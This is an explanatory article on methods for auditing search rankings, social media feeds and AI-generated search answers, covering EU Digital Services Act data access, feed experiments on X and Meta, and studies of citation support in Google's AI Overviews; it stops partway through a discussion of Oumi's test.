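Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms and search engines to give researchers data. It applies to services that reach about 45 million people a month in the EU, or 10% of the population. Peers (2026) reports in *Digital Services Act* that the European Commission added ChatGPT as a search engine in August 2026. The Act also requires these companies to commission audits, but Article 40 lets researchers investigate for themselves.

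The article grants two separate rights. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) explains the difference, and *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) adds details from a talk by Katrin Weller of the German social science institute GESIS.

| | Article 40(12) | Article 40(4) |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Public in the service's interface | Not public, such as records of interactions |
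| Who decides | The platform | The regulator where the platform has its EU base, usually Ireland |
| Institutional affiliation | Not necessary | Necessary |
| In effect | Since 2023 | Fully since October 2025 |

Under either right, researchers must be independent of commercial interests and able to protect the data, but they need not be in the EU. Their research must also help identify or understand "systemic risks" in the EU, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to elections or public health. A study of dangerous medical answers could qualify, but a study of bad lawn advice probably could not.

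The non-public data would be more valuable to an outside auditor, since it could include records of what a feed showed to whom. A "delegated act" adopted in 2025 sets out the detailed rules for obtaining it, and the procedure is long. *Article 40(4) Of The Digital Services Act*, a note by the law firm Matheson, describes how it works in Ireland. The regulator assesses the application in full and, if satisfied, sends the platform a reasoned request for the data. The platform can ask for changes or challenge the request under Irish law, and the dispute may go to mediation. The regulator can withdraw access even after granting it.

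When Matheson wrote, some time after February 2026, the Irish regulator had sent no such request and had reportedly rejected one application. According to Bruns's notes on Weller's talk, regulators had approved no applications by 16 September 2026, almost a year after the right took full effect. Weller also said that researchers have to guess what data a company holds before they can ask for it. The Act requires platforms to publish catalogues of their data, but she described these as superficial so far.

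The right to public data has been in effect for longer, and most of the enforcement has concerned X. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, including €40 million for obstructing researchers. Drawing on the Commission's published reasons, Marsh and Seiling report that X had no procedure for assessing applications during the first five months, and that in May 2024 it accepted 4.7% of them. Only three employees worked on the applications, all part-time. The access X did offer matched a product anyone could buy for $5,000 a month.

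The Commission rejected X's practice of charging researchers and turning away those without an institution or outside the EU. *Digital Services Act*, from the German outlet Netzpolitik, adds that the Commission treats a wait of more than two months as undue delay. It also reports that researchers who meet the conditions may scrape public data without asking the platform first. That matters for audits of events such as elections, which can be over before an application succeeds.

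Researchers can also go to court to get data. On 17 February 2026, a Berlin court ordered X to give Democracy Reporting International, a non-profit that wanted to study risks before Hungary's elections, unrestricted access to its public data, without quotas, until 30 June. Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering (2026) report in *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* that under the ruling researchers can sue where they are based. The group had lost an earlier case because it waited too long to sue, and German courts may doubt that a case is urgent after a delay of only one or two months.

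In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to comply, which promises free access, quicker decisions and terms of service that no longer forbid eligible researchers to scrape. The Brussels Times' *EU accepts X's overhaul plan but flags critical gaps in compliance* reports that X has six months to make the changes, after which an external auditor will assess them. An EU board that coordinates oversight of the Act had called the plan insufficient. Samuel (2026), in *X's Data Access Remedies Are a Win for Researchers*, notes that X had not granted direct access to any researcher in one shared tracker of applications. Nobody can tell whether the plan works until researchers apply under the new rules.

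### Checking supplied data against what users see

An operator that supplies data also controls what is left out. The best check is to collect some of the same results independently, which the Netzpolitik article gives as one reason why scraping matters. An auditor can record the screens of test accounts and volunteers, without telling the operator which ones, and compare the recordings with the supplied data. The auditor should look for items that appeared on a screen but are missing from the data, and for items that the data lists as displayed but the recording shows were not. The auditor should also check that positions and times match.

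This check can be fairly small. If the data omit 1% of displayed items at random, a sample of 300 displayed items has a 95% chance of including at least one that was omitted. But omissions are often not random, so the auditor needs a separate sample for each kind of device, country or account that the audit covers. If a log omits everything from the mobile app, for example, the auditor won't discover this by checking desktop screens, however large the sample.

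A mismatch can have an innocent cause, such as a post that its author deleted or a clock set to another time zone, so the auditor should ask for an explanation before alleging anything. A perfect match verifies only what appears on screens, which excludes the predicted chance that a user will like a post and the posts that the system considered and left out. Checking those requires white-box access, because someone has to run the dated copy of the model on the logged inputs and see whether it reproduces the logged scores.

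### Choosing the queries

Two careful audits of the same system can report very different error rates because they test different sets of queries. Suppose an answer system gets 4% of common queries wrong and 20% of rare ones. If common queries make up 90% of all searches, a random sample of searches from the log will give an error rate of 5.6%. Suppose also that most rare queries occur only once, so rare queries make up 60% of the distinct queries in the log. A sample that counts each distinct query once will give 13.6%. Experts who write only rare, difficult questions will find 20%. Each figure is correct for its own set of queries, but only the 5.6% is the chance that a typical search goes wrong.

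Logged queries are the right choice for estimating how often users see errors, but outside auditors can rarely get them except from volunteers or old public collections. Lists of trending searches are current and easy to get, but they lean towards news, sport and celebrities. They are also a poor test of AI Overviews if Google withholds answers on breaking news, as it says it does. An auditor who repeats a trending query a month later may be asking about an event that is over.

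Benchmark queries come from published test sets, often with grades attached, which makes systems easy to compare. But the operator can download them too and may have tuned its system on them. Experts can write queries about rare but serious harms, such as mixing two weedkillers, that a random sample might never contain. The result depends, though, on what the experts thought of. Rezk and colleagues acknowledge a related problem in their workshops, where they chose the queries and participants may have been worse at judging results for searches they would never have made.

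A sensible audit might use both a random sample of logged queries and a set written by experts, and report the results for each separately. Averaging the two results together is misleading unless the auditor weights each kind of query by how often people search for it.

### Place, time, history and chance

A browser in Paris and one in Hong Kong may get different results because of their locations, but also because one search ran an hour later, one browser had a history, or the search engine varies its results at random. Auditors usually address this with paired queries, where the same query is sent at the same time under conditions that differ only in the factor under study. This is why Ulloa and colleagues synchronised their agents and wiped the browsers between searches.

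Pairing doesn't remove random variation, so the auditor also needs twins, meaning two agents with identical settings in the same place. Suppose the Paris twins have 8 of their top 10 results in common, while the Paris and Hong Kong agents share only 5. Chance produces about two differences, so location accounts for about three of the five differences between Paris and Hong Kong. Without the twins, the auditor would have attributed all five to location. Ulloa and colleagues used several machines and internet addresses under the same conditions to capture variation from unknown sources.

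Repeating the queries over hours or days shows how stable the results are. Starting on the day of the 2020 US election, Ulloa and colleagues sent three election queries 330 times over more than four days. But they used only one machine per region and engine, so a single crash could lose the rest of that machine's results.

Repeats matter even more for answer systems, which may write a different reply each time. If a system answers a query badly in 3 runs out of 10, an auditor who asks once has a 70% chance of recording a good answer. Across many queries this doesn't bias the estimated error rate, because other queries with inconsistent answers will happen to fail. But a list of failures from a single run is unreliable, because some of those queries will pass when the auditor runs them again, even if nobody has changed the system.

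### How many queries to send

For a random sample of independent queries, the number needed to estimate an error rate *p* to within a margin *d*, at 95% confidence, is

$$n=\frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

The auditor has to guess *p* first, perhaps from a small pilot. If *p* is near 10% and the margin is 2 percentage points, *n* is 3.84 × 0.1 × 0.9 / 0.0004, or about 865 usable results. Cutting the margin to 1 point takes four times as many, about 3,460. If the auditor expects to lose a fifth of the queries to captchas and crashes, the audit should start with about 1,080 queries to get 865 usable results. The extra queries restore the sample size but do not correct any bias if the failures are concentrated in one group.

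Queries are often not independent. If an auditor writes five versions of each question about lawns, the versions tend to succeed or fail together, so the fifth adds less information than the first. The auditor therefore multiplies the sample size by the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of queries per topic and ρ measures how alike their results are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With five versions and a ρ of 0.3, the design effect is 2.2, and the audit needs about 1,900 queries on about 380 topics. Repeats of the same query also form clusters, so asking many different questions once is better for estimating the overall rate than asking a few questions many times.

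Comparing two places takes a larger sample. If the true error rates are 10% in one city and 12% in another, an auditor who sends different queries to each needs about 3,800 queries per city for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the auditor instead sends the same queries to both cities, and only 6% of the queries succeed in only one of them, about 1,200 queries are enough.

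## Auditing search rankings and social media feeds

To measure how a ranking system affects search results, an auditor has to separate its effect from what was available to rank and from what users chose. Suppose 70% of 1,000 results for searches about lawn weeds come from shops. This doesn't show that the search engine favours shops, because if shops publish 70% of the web's pages on lawn weeds, an engine that picked pages at random would produce about the same figure. Users affect the results too, since someone who types "buy weedkiller" has asked for a shop.

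Counting the audience of each item in a feed at three points can help separate the effects of ranking from those of users' choices. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) describes a study of political news on Facebook that used data on 208 million American adults. The potential audience of a link was everyone who could have seen it, the exposed audience was everyone whose feed displayed it, and the engaged audience was everyone who clicked, liked, shared or commented. Liberal and conservative audiences overlapped less at each step. The change from potential to exposed audience mostly reflects the ranking, and the change from exposed to engaged audience mostly reflects users' choices. The potential audience also depends on earlier choices, because users pick their friends, groups and pages.

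The apparent effect of the ranking also depends on what the auditor counts. In *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'*, solomonmg points out that Facebook's ranking increased the separation between the two audiences when the researchers counted whole websites, but made no difference when they counted individual links. YouTube as a whole, for example, has a politically mixed audience, but many of its videos do not, so counting links is the better method.

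### Description, baselines and random assignment

The simplest way to audit a ranking or feed is to describe its results. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, recorded the first 100 posts that volunteers would see in X's algorithmic feed, the For You tab. A language model labelled 33% of these posts liberal and 17% conservative. A feed that simply matched users' tastes would also lean liberal, because 46% of the people in the experiment were Democrats and only 21% were Republicans, so these shares alone don't show that the algorithm favours liberals.

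A second design compares the ranked list with a baseline list that the ranking did not produce. The researchers also recorded what each volunteer would see in the Following tab, which shows posts from accounts the user follows, newest first. Compared with this chronological feed, posts in the algorithmic feed were 20% more likely to be conservative and only 3% more likely to be liberal, the opposite of the slant suggested by describing the algorithmic feed alone. Posts from news organisations made up 27% of the chronological feed but 11% of the algorithmic feed, while the share from political activists was 22% in the chronological feed and 27% in the algorithmic feed.

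Time order, however, favors accounts that post often. A newspaper that posts fifty times a day gets fifty times as much space as a person who posts once. Some of the fall in news posts may come from removing that advantage. The algorithmic feed also adds posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, so the comparison mixes the effects of adding and reordering posts. An auditor could partly separate these effects by looking only at posts from followed accounts.

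The right baseline depends on the complaint. To check whether shops rank higher than their pages deserve, the auditor needs a ranking of the pages by graded quality. To check whether a user's history distorts the results, the auditor needs results for the same search from a browser with no history.

Neither design shows how a ranking affects people. Comparing users who chose the algorithmic feed with users who chose the chronological one would not either, because the two groups differ. In this experiment, 63% of those who had chosen the chronological feed had a college education, compared with 56% of the others. The third design, random assignment, makes the groups alike on average, even in traits nobody measured. It requires many willing participants, and it measures the effect of the whole feed rather than of any one part.

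### Google results for 5,883 Swiss candidates

In *Campaigning through the lens of Google*, Rohrbach, Makhortykh and Sydorova (2025) audited Google searches for all 5,883 candidates in Switzerland's 2023 federal elections. Virtual agents (scripted browsers) entered each candidate's first and last name into google.ch from addresses in Zürich, about three weeks before the vote and again in the last week. They recorded 594,126 text results in the first round and 644,558 in the second, or roughly 100 to 110 per candidate in each round.

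The agents recorded 1.8 million images in the first round and 3.6 million in the second. A change at Google or in how many images the agents loaded could explain the doubling, so comparing percentages between the rounds is safer than comparing counts.

To measure how prominent news sources were, the researchers gave each result a weight of 1 divided by its rank *r*, then calculated the share of the total weight that went to news media:

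$$\text{media source prominence}=\frac{\sum_{i\in\text{media}}1/r_i}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}1/r_j}$$

Suppose a search for a candidate returns a news article, a government page and another news article, in that order. The news articles are two of three results, or 67%, but their prominence is (1 + 1/3)/(1 + 1/2 + 1/3), or 73%. If the government page moved to first place, their prominence would drop to 45%. In a list of 100 results, positions 11 to 100 hold 44% of the total prominence, although few people look that far, so an auditor interested in what voters see should also calculate prominence for the first ten results alone.

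Rohrbach and colleagues compared the share of women in image results with the share of women among the candidates and found that women were slightly underrepresented. The choice of baseline matters. In an earlier audit of political image searches in 60 countries, about 29% of the people shown were women, which would be low for a country where women hold 40% of parliamentary seats and high for one where they hold 15%. In the Swiss results, images of women also showed a disproportionate share of pleasant emotions, especially for candidates on the right. Some of that difference may come from Amazon's image-recognition software, which labelled the emotions and might detect smiles more readily on women's faces.

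The paper gives two incompatible summaries of its results for text searches. According to the abstract, Google prioritized media sources, "but less so for women politicians". According to the introduction, searches for women returned more links to media sources and ranked them higher. Anyone citing the finding would need to check its direction in the detailed results.

A difference in either direction wouldn't show what caused it. If newspapers write less about women, Google has fewer news articles about them to rank, and the researchers expected search results to reproduce such imbalances. A better test of the ranking would compare men and women with equal press coverage. The researchers also report that search results predicted the votes candidates received, but well-known politicians tend to get both more coverage and more votes, so this doesn't show that the search results changed anyone's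 vote.

Auditors can also use the wording of a query as a baseline. In *Search engines in polarized media environment*, Makhortykh, Rorhbach and colleagues (2025) searched Google and Bing before the 2024 US presidential election with queries about Democrats, queries about Republicans and neutral queries. Both engines tended to favour left-leaning media, but how strongly they did so differed between the queries about Democrats and those about Republicans. Location and date had little effect on the ordinary results but more on extra features such as news boxes.

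Auditors can use neutral queries to measure how much partisan wording changes the results. These queries don't explain why left-leaning outlets appear so often overall. If more of the large outlets lean left, that could happen without any political preference in the ranking. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) notes that real users' queries also differ in their politics. Two voters can therefore see different sources because they typed different words, even if the engine has no information about either of them.

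### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In the summer of 2023, Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned active American users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. They worked without X's involvement and recruited participants through the polling company YouGov; 4,965 completed the final survey. At the start, 76% of participants used the algorithmic feed, X's default, and the rest used the chronological one. The study therefore contained two experiments, one that switched the algorithm on for some chronological-feed users and another that switched it off for some algorithmic-feed users.

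| Outcome after seven weeks | Stayed chronological | Switched to algorithmic | Stayed algorithmic | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave priority to issues important to Republicans | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Considered the Trump investigations unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Followed a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

Switching the algorithm on made people 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues such as inflation, immigration and crime. It also made them 5.5 points more likely to consider the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively.

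With so many survey questions, a few differences could arise by chance, so the researchers combined all the questions about policies and current news into one index. The index showed a small but fairly clear conservative shift of 0.12 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), with a 95% confidence interval of 0.04 to 0.21.

The algorithm had no detectable effect on partisanship or affective polarization, which is hostility towards the opposing party. The estimated effect on a combined measure of the two was −0.004 standard deviations. Party loyalty may be too stable to change in seven weeks. The changes in opinion seem to have come mostly from Republicans and independents, but the sample was too small to test this reliably.

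About 85% of participants reported staying on their assigned feed always or most of the time, and data from a browser extension showed a similar rate among those who installed it. The main analysis compares people by the feed they were assigned, regardless of which one they used. This keeps the groups comparable but slightly understates the effect of the feed itself.

### Why switching the algorithm off changed so little

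Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on any of these opinions. A small sample is unlikely to explain the lack of a significant effect, because this half of the study had 3,759 participants and the other half had 1,206.

Gauthier and colleagues propose that the algorithm has a lasting effect through the accounts it leads people to follow. They examined the accounts followed by 2,387 participants. Turning the algorithm on made users more likely to follow conservative accounts, particularly those of conservative political activists, but had no effect on whether they followed news outlets. Users keep seeing posts from these accounts after they return to the chronological feed.

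The researchers checked this by comparing participants' chronological feeds at the end of the experiment. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher for people who had spent seven weeks with the algorithm than for people who had never switched. Someone who turns off the algorithm after years of use would therefore still see many posts from accounts it had recommended. A chronological feed is also an imperfect baseline, because past rankings have already influenced it.

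The asymmetry might also arise because people who choose a chronological feed react differently to political posts. It remained when the researchers adjusted the groups to match in age, education and other recorded characteristics, but they could not rule out differences they had not measured, such as a stronger desire for control. A direct test would be to switch off the algorithm for some users and also unfollow the accounts it had led them to.

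### The 2020 experiment on Facebook and Instagram

Before the X study, the most prominent evidence came from an experiment that academics ran with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, during the 2020 US election. For three months, consenting users saw either the normal algorithmic feed or a chronological one. Iyer reports that on Facebook, the chronological feed reduced the share of content from politically like-minded sources from 53.7% to 48.1% and cut uncivil content by almost half. It also increased the share of content from untrustworthy sources by more than two-thirds. The researchers found no significant effect on polarization, knowledge of the election or political participation.

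That result agrees with the X experiment, where switching the algorithm off also left attitudes unchanged. Meta's algorithm may still have affected users' politics earlier, because most of them had already used it for years. The X experiment doesn't prove that it did, since X carried more political discussion and had a different algorithm.

The Meta experiment also could not fully remove the algorithm's influence. Participants' friends still had algorithmic feeds, which affected the posts those friends saw and passed on. Participants in the chronological group also spent less time on Meta's platforms and more on TikTok and YouTube, which have their own algorithms. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) warns that randomised trials on social media rest on assumptions that often fail for effects on society as a whole. For instance, if politicians write angrier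 posts because the algorithm rewards them, both groups will see angrier posts, and comparing the groups will miss the effect.

The algorithmic feed used as the control also changed partway through the experiment. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out that Meta introduced 63 emergency "break-glass" changes around the election to make untrustworthy news less visible, and that the 2023 article on the experiment did not report them. Using a separate dataset from Meta, they estimate that the share of news views going to untrustworthy news fell by around 24%. They argue that readers could wrongly conclude that Facebook's usual algorithm was as good at limiting misinformation as the modified version.

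The original researchers found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. The emergency changes may have reduced such content by 24% from 3 November until the experiment ended on 23 December, a little over half of its length. If so, the algorithmic feed would have had about 32% less without them, which would weaken the original finding but not reverse it. The 32% figure is approximate because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently and a surge of false claims after the election could have hidden a larger reduction.

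The original researchers replied that their results applied to the algorithm Facebook was using at the time. According to Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*, they said their overall conclusions still stood and that they had warned in their article that a different ranking system might give different results. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, said Facebook had announced the changes publicly but the researchers had not discussed them widely. Meta said it had been forthcoming.

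Their reply is reasonable for the findings about attitudes, because the criticism is mainly about what users saw and applies to attitudes only if untrustworthy content affects them. However, a result that applies only to an algorithm's emergency settings is much less useful than one about its normal settings. An auditor can reduce this risk by recording the control group's feed throughout the experiment and analysing the periods before and after any sudden change separately.

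Meta's involvement remains controversial. UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) notes that a newer study had 30 authors, 12 of them current or former Meta employees, and that all its measurements relied on Meta's own systems. The lead academics took no money from Meta and had the final say over the text. Working independently of a platform also has drawbacks. Gauthier and colleagues had a smaller sample than they might have had with X's cooperation, and they relied mostly on participants' word that they had used the assigned feed.

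### Reordering feeds with a browser extension

Researchers who want to test a different ranking usually need the platform to run it, and CSMaP's *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025) notes that platforms rarely agree. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) describes a method that doesn't need the platform's cooperation. Participants in the United States installed a browser extension that intercepted their For You feed as X sent it to the browser. A remote server reordered the posts, and the browser displayed them in the new order. This added about three seconds when the feed first loaded, including for the control groups.

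On the server, a language model checked each political post for eight features, including hostility towards the other party and support for undemocratic practices. The researchers classed a post as hostile if it had at least four of them. In one experiment, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed, and in the other it added more of them. The researchers couldn't access X's full collection of posts, so they took the extra posts from other participants' feeds.

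The study ran for ten days during the 2024 election campaign, with three days of normal use followed by seven days of reordering. Of the 1,256 people who completed it, 727 were in the first experiment and 529 in the second. Each experiment had its own control group.

Participants rated their feelings towards the opposing party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Moving hostile posts down made those feelings 2.11 degrees warmer, and adding such posts made them 2.48 degrees colder. The 95% confidence intervals were 0.15 to 4.06 and 0.17 to 4.79 degrees, so either effect could be close to zero or almost twice the estimate. Participants who saw fewer hostile posts also reported less anger and sadness while using the feed, but this difference was gone by the final survey.

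The X experiment found no effect on hostility towards the other party, but switching between X's two feeds changes many kinds of content at once. Piccardi and colleagues made a more specific change by moving hostile posts down, which reduced participants' exposure to them by 91%.

The researchers found no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts, so an operator might hope to adopt the new ranking without losing activity. However, the researchers acknowledge that a larger study might find a change. The extension can reorder the posts that X has already selected, but it cannot test what would happen if X selected different ones. It worked only in desktop browsers, and the researchers recruited only people whose feeds contained at least 5% political content.

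### Causes that these designs cannot separate

Gauthier and colleagues showed that X's algorithm promoted conservative posts in 2023, but they could not determine which part of it was responsible. The model might have favoured posts that attracted more engagement, regardless of their politics. Posts in the algorithmic feed averaged 13,212 likes, against 2,781 in the chronological one, but this does not confirm that explanation, because posts also gain likes when an algorithm promotes them. Alternatively, the stage that gathers candidate posts might have selected more from conservative activists, or X might have deliberately boosted certain accounts.

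Gauthier and colleagues cite earlier research which found that the algorithm already favoured right-wing content when Twitter, now X, introduced it in 2016. Elon Musk's purchase of the company in 2022 therefore cannot fully explain why the algorithm favours such content. This evidence doesn't show whether the cause is a preference for engaging posts or a problem in how the system selects candidate posts.

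The search audits have the same limitation, since any of several stages in Google's process could cause news about a candidate to rank low. Piccardi and colleagues knew exactly how their own server had reordered the posts, but not why X had chosen those posts. To find the cause, someone with access to the system would have to change one component, keep everything else the same, and see whether the results change.

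## Auditing AI-generated answers and their citations

When a search engine ranks a poor page first, the user can at least open the page and judge it. An AI-written answer often combines several pages, so an auditor has to check both the answer and the pages it draws on.

### Checking one answer step by step

In a hypothetical example, an AI system answers the query "does weed and feed work on lawns" with "Weed-and-feed kills dandelions, clover and moss. It works best in spring. Keep pets off the lawn for 24 hours." The first two sentences link to page A, a gardening guide, and the third links to page B, a manufacturer's safety label. The audit has six steps.

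1. Record the answer as the user sees it, with the date, the place and the link attached to each sentence. Google shortens long overviews until the user clicks "Show more", so a recording program has to click it too.
2. Save pages A and B at once, and note any cited page that the program can't read.
3. Split the answer into atomic claims that make sense on their own. "It works best in spring" becomes "Weed-and-feed works best in spring".
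4. Compare each claim with the linked page and give a verdict.
5. Have two people grade a sample of the claims independently, with enough claims from each kind of verdict to show where the checker goes wrong.
6. Report contradicted claims separately from claims that the pages don't address.

| Claim | Wording on the linked page | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Weed-and-feed kills dandelions | "Controls dandelion and clover" | Supported |
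| Weed-and-feed kills clover | "Controls dandelion and clover" | Supported |
| Weed-and-feed kills moss | No mention of moss | Not addressed |
| Weed-and-feed works best in spring | "Apply in spring for best results" | Supported |
| Pets should stay off the lawn for 24 hours | "Keep pets away for 48 hours" | Contradicted |

Three of the five claims have support, one is contradicted and one is not addressed. A single "unsupported" rate of 40% would hide an important difference between the last two. The label gave the right waiting time but the answer got it wrong, which could harm a pet. The moss claim may well be true, since some of these products contain a moss killer, and the model may have learned that in training.

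The score also depends on what the auditor counts. Only the second of the three sentences is fully supported by its cited page, as the first fails on moss and the third on the waiting time. Counting sentences therefore gives 33% instead of 60%, and counting fully supported answers gives zero. If page B mentioned moss, the moss claim would pass an audit that accepts any page cited in the answer but fail one that accepts only the page linked to that sentence.

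### 98,020 claims from Google's AI Overviews

Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, applied this method on a large scale. Between 13 March and 21 April 2026, they collected trending queries from Google every day and ran 55,393 searches in fresh browsers in Northern Virginia. Google displayed an AI Overview for 13.7% of the queries, but for 64.7% of those that began with a question word such as "how" or "is".

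The lower figure is weak evidence of how often Google searches in general produce an overview, because sport supplied 51% of the queries and two-word queries, the most common length, produced one only 3.4% of the time. The rate for politics queries was also low, at 7.5%, which fits Google's stated caution on sensitive topics, although the rate for health queries was 26.6%.

A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, split the overviews into claims and judged 98,020 of them against the text of the cited pages. It found clear support for 84.6% and vaguer support for another 4.4%. For 7.0%, no cited page that the researchers could retrieve addressed the claim. For example, one overview named AXS as a seller of Coachella festival tickets, but none of its sources mentioned AXS.

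The remaining 4.1% involved contradictions. For 2.7%, a cited page contradicted the claim, as when an overview described Artemis II as orbiting the Moon but a source explained that it would only loop around it. For 1.4%, the cited pages contradicted each other.

In total, 11.0% of claims lacked proper support. But an average overview contained about 13 claims, and 58% of overviews had at least one that lacked support.

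Some of the 11.0% unsupported share comes from the study's method. The researchers did not collect text from Facebook, YouTube and similar sites. If those pages backed every contradicted or unaddressed claim in the overviews that cited them, the share would fall to about 5.3%. Timing also affected the results in the climate category, which consisted largely of weather queries. Only 48% of claims there had support, mainly because the forecasts had changed by the time the crawler saved the pages, often hours or days later.

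Nobody can check these verdicts by running the queries again. When the same query produced an overview on two different dates, the text was identical in only 0.06% of cases, and the two answers shared on average about 16% of their combined links. An auditor who hasn't saved the answer and its sources cannot defend a finding that the operator disputes.

### How reliable the automated checker was

Two annotators checked the splitting step on 100 overviews. Only 24 of the 1,379 claims were faulty, but the model missed 273 facts, about one in six. In the paper's own example, an overview of the 2026 NFL Draft names four television channels, but the extracted claims leave out one, ESPN.

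The prompt also told the model to leave out advice and instructions. In the lawn answer, that rule would remove the sentence about pets, which would raise the supported share from 60% to 75% and eliminate the only contradicted claim. The rule matters most for medical answers, which are often mostly advice.

To check the verdicts, the annotators graded 100 claims, 20 for each of the model's five labels. They agreed with the model on 98 and found that it had overstated the support for the other two. But 20 claims per label is a small sample. One mistake among the 20 claims labelled as clearly supported is compatible with a true error rate from under 1% to about 25%, and that label covers 82,933 claims. If 5% of those claims had no support, the unsupported share would be about 15% instead of 11%.

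The check on unaddressed claims has another weakness. The annotators compared each claim with the pages the model had matched to it, but the prompt instructed the model to match no pages to claims it classified as unaddressed. If the model failed to match a supporting passage, the annotators could have missed it too.

### Where the citations come from

The median overview cited eight pages. On average, 29.8% of the domains cited in an overview did not appear on the first page of results for the same query. Xu and colleagues conclude that Google uses a different mechanism to select sources for overviews than to rank ordinary results. Google describes overviews as "backed up by top web results". Both claims could be true, because Google's AI features may split a query into several searches, and a page that ranks high for one of these may not rank high for the original query.

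The cited sites were also more credible on average, scoring 0.73 against 0.61 for the first-page results. The score runs from 0 to 1 and combines several sets of ratings of news sites. Much of the gap seems to come from user-generated content such as social media posts, which made up 41% of first-page links but only 14% of citations. The researchers also tried three other rating systems, each time comparing only the sites that the other system covered too. With two of the three, the gap shrank to less than 0.01.

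Xu and colleagues found that the quality of sources was largely independent of how well they supported the model's claims, so operators who choose better sources shouldn't expect the model to report them more accurately.

AI also wrote some of the cited pages. *Synthetic Sources?* examines the pages that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity cited in response to 712 queries about politics, health and the environment, most of them based on real users' questions. The researchers could read 19,154 of the 26,266 cited pages, and the Pangram detector classed about 16% of the readable pages as AI-generated. The reported share was highest for Copilot, at 28%, and lowest for ChatGPT, at 7%. The comparison is rough because the ChatGPT figure is a share of all the pages it cited, including those the researchers could not read.

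Pangram made no mistakes on 200 human-written texts. But it classed 31% of 105 articles as human-written, though they came from sites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-generated material. If all those articles were AI-generated and the detector misses the same share elsewhere, the true figure would be about 23%. An AI-written page may be correct, but it is weaker evidence for an AI-written answer because both may contain the same invented fact.

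### Two answers on the same page

An auditor can find some errors by comparing two answers that Google displays together, without opening any cited page. The results may include both an AI Overview and a featured snippet, which is a passage copied from one web page. For *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2026) ran 1,508 queries about baby care and pregnancy in April 2025. Overviews appeared for 84% of the queries, and both features appeared for 322.

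Human coders found the two answers inconsistent on about a third of those 322 pages. The share rose to 41% when they compared only the text that Google had highlighted, which is all a hurried parent might read. Few pages (1.8%) had direct contradictions, such as "safe" against "unsafe". Differing numbers accounted for 18.7%, and the rest involved mismatches such as different age limits or levels of risk. Questions beginning with "when" had the worst results, with differing numbers on 57% of pages.

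This comparison doesn't show which answer is wrong, and two answers that agree may share a mistake. The result also covers only the one-fifth of queries for which both features appeared.

The researchers found another 157 overviews in the code of the results pages that Google had hidden from users. On pages that also had a snippet, 31% of the hidden overviews agreed with it, compared with 67% of the visible ones. The hidden overviews often contained anti-abortion or anti-vaccination material. Google apparently generates some overviews and then withholds the worse ones. An auditor who copies the code without checking what is visible would count errors that no user saw.

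### Medical answers graded on physicians' criteria

Neither audit measured whether the answers were true. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) graded each answer for both citation support and medical quality. In September 2026 they sent Google 3,611 questions from HealthBench, an OpenAI test set in which physicians wrote separate criteria for each question. An answer might earn 7 points for stating that antibiotics don't treat viral infections, or lose 8 for recommending a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after a missed one. Google returned an overview for 96.4% of the questions.

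GPT-4.1 graded the overviews and gave them 38.2% of the available points, with 54.2% on accuracy and 21.6% on completeness. The physicians wrote the criteria for chatbots that give somewhat longer answers, so the grading is harsh on short ones. Omissions accounted for 89% of the lost accuracy points, and stated errors for 11%.

For 2,065 of the overviews, physicians had named a specific inaccurate or potentially harmful claim to avoid, and 22.2% of these overviews made at least one such claim. A general check for factual errors missed many of these claims. GPT-4.1 graded 861 overviews on whether they contained any factually incorrect information, and 93.4% passed, but 28% of those that passed contained something the physicians had warned against. Auditors looking for dangerous mistakes should therefore list them in advance.

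The researchers checked whether citations supported the statements using HallOumi, a model built to compare statements with sources. It could score only about half of the 24,060 statements. Another 21% were factual statements with no citation, and most of the rest were headings or had links to pages the researchers could not read. HallOumi found support for 47.1% of the statements it scored. In one unsupported statement, an overview told a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, although none of the cited pages gave that instruction.

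HallOumi was stricter than people on a sample of 100 statements. It recognised 76.1% of the supported statements and 90.9% of the unsupported ones. Correcting for these errors raises the estimated share of supported statements from 47.1% to (0.471 + 0.909 − 1)/(0.761 + 0.909 − 1), or 56.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from 45.3% to 68.6%.

### Oumi's test and Google's objections

The start-up Oumi, which makes HallOumi, had already used it to test AI Overviews for *The New York Times*. The questions came from SimpleQA, an OpenAI benchmark of short factual questions. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, Oumi examined 4,326 searches, with one round in October 2025 and another in February 2026, after Google had moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3.

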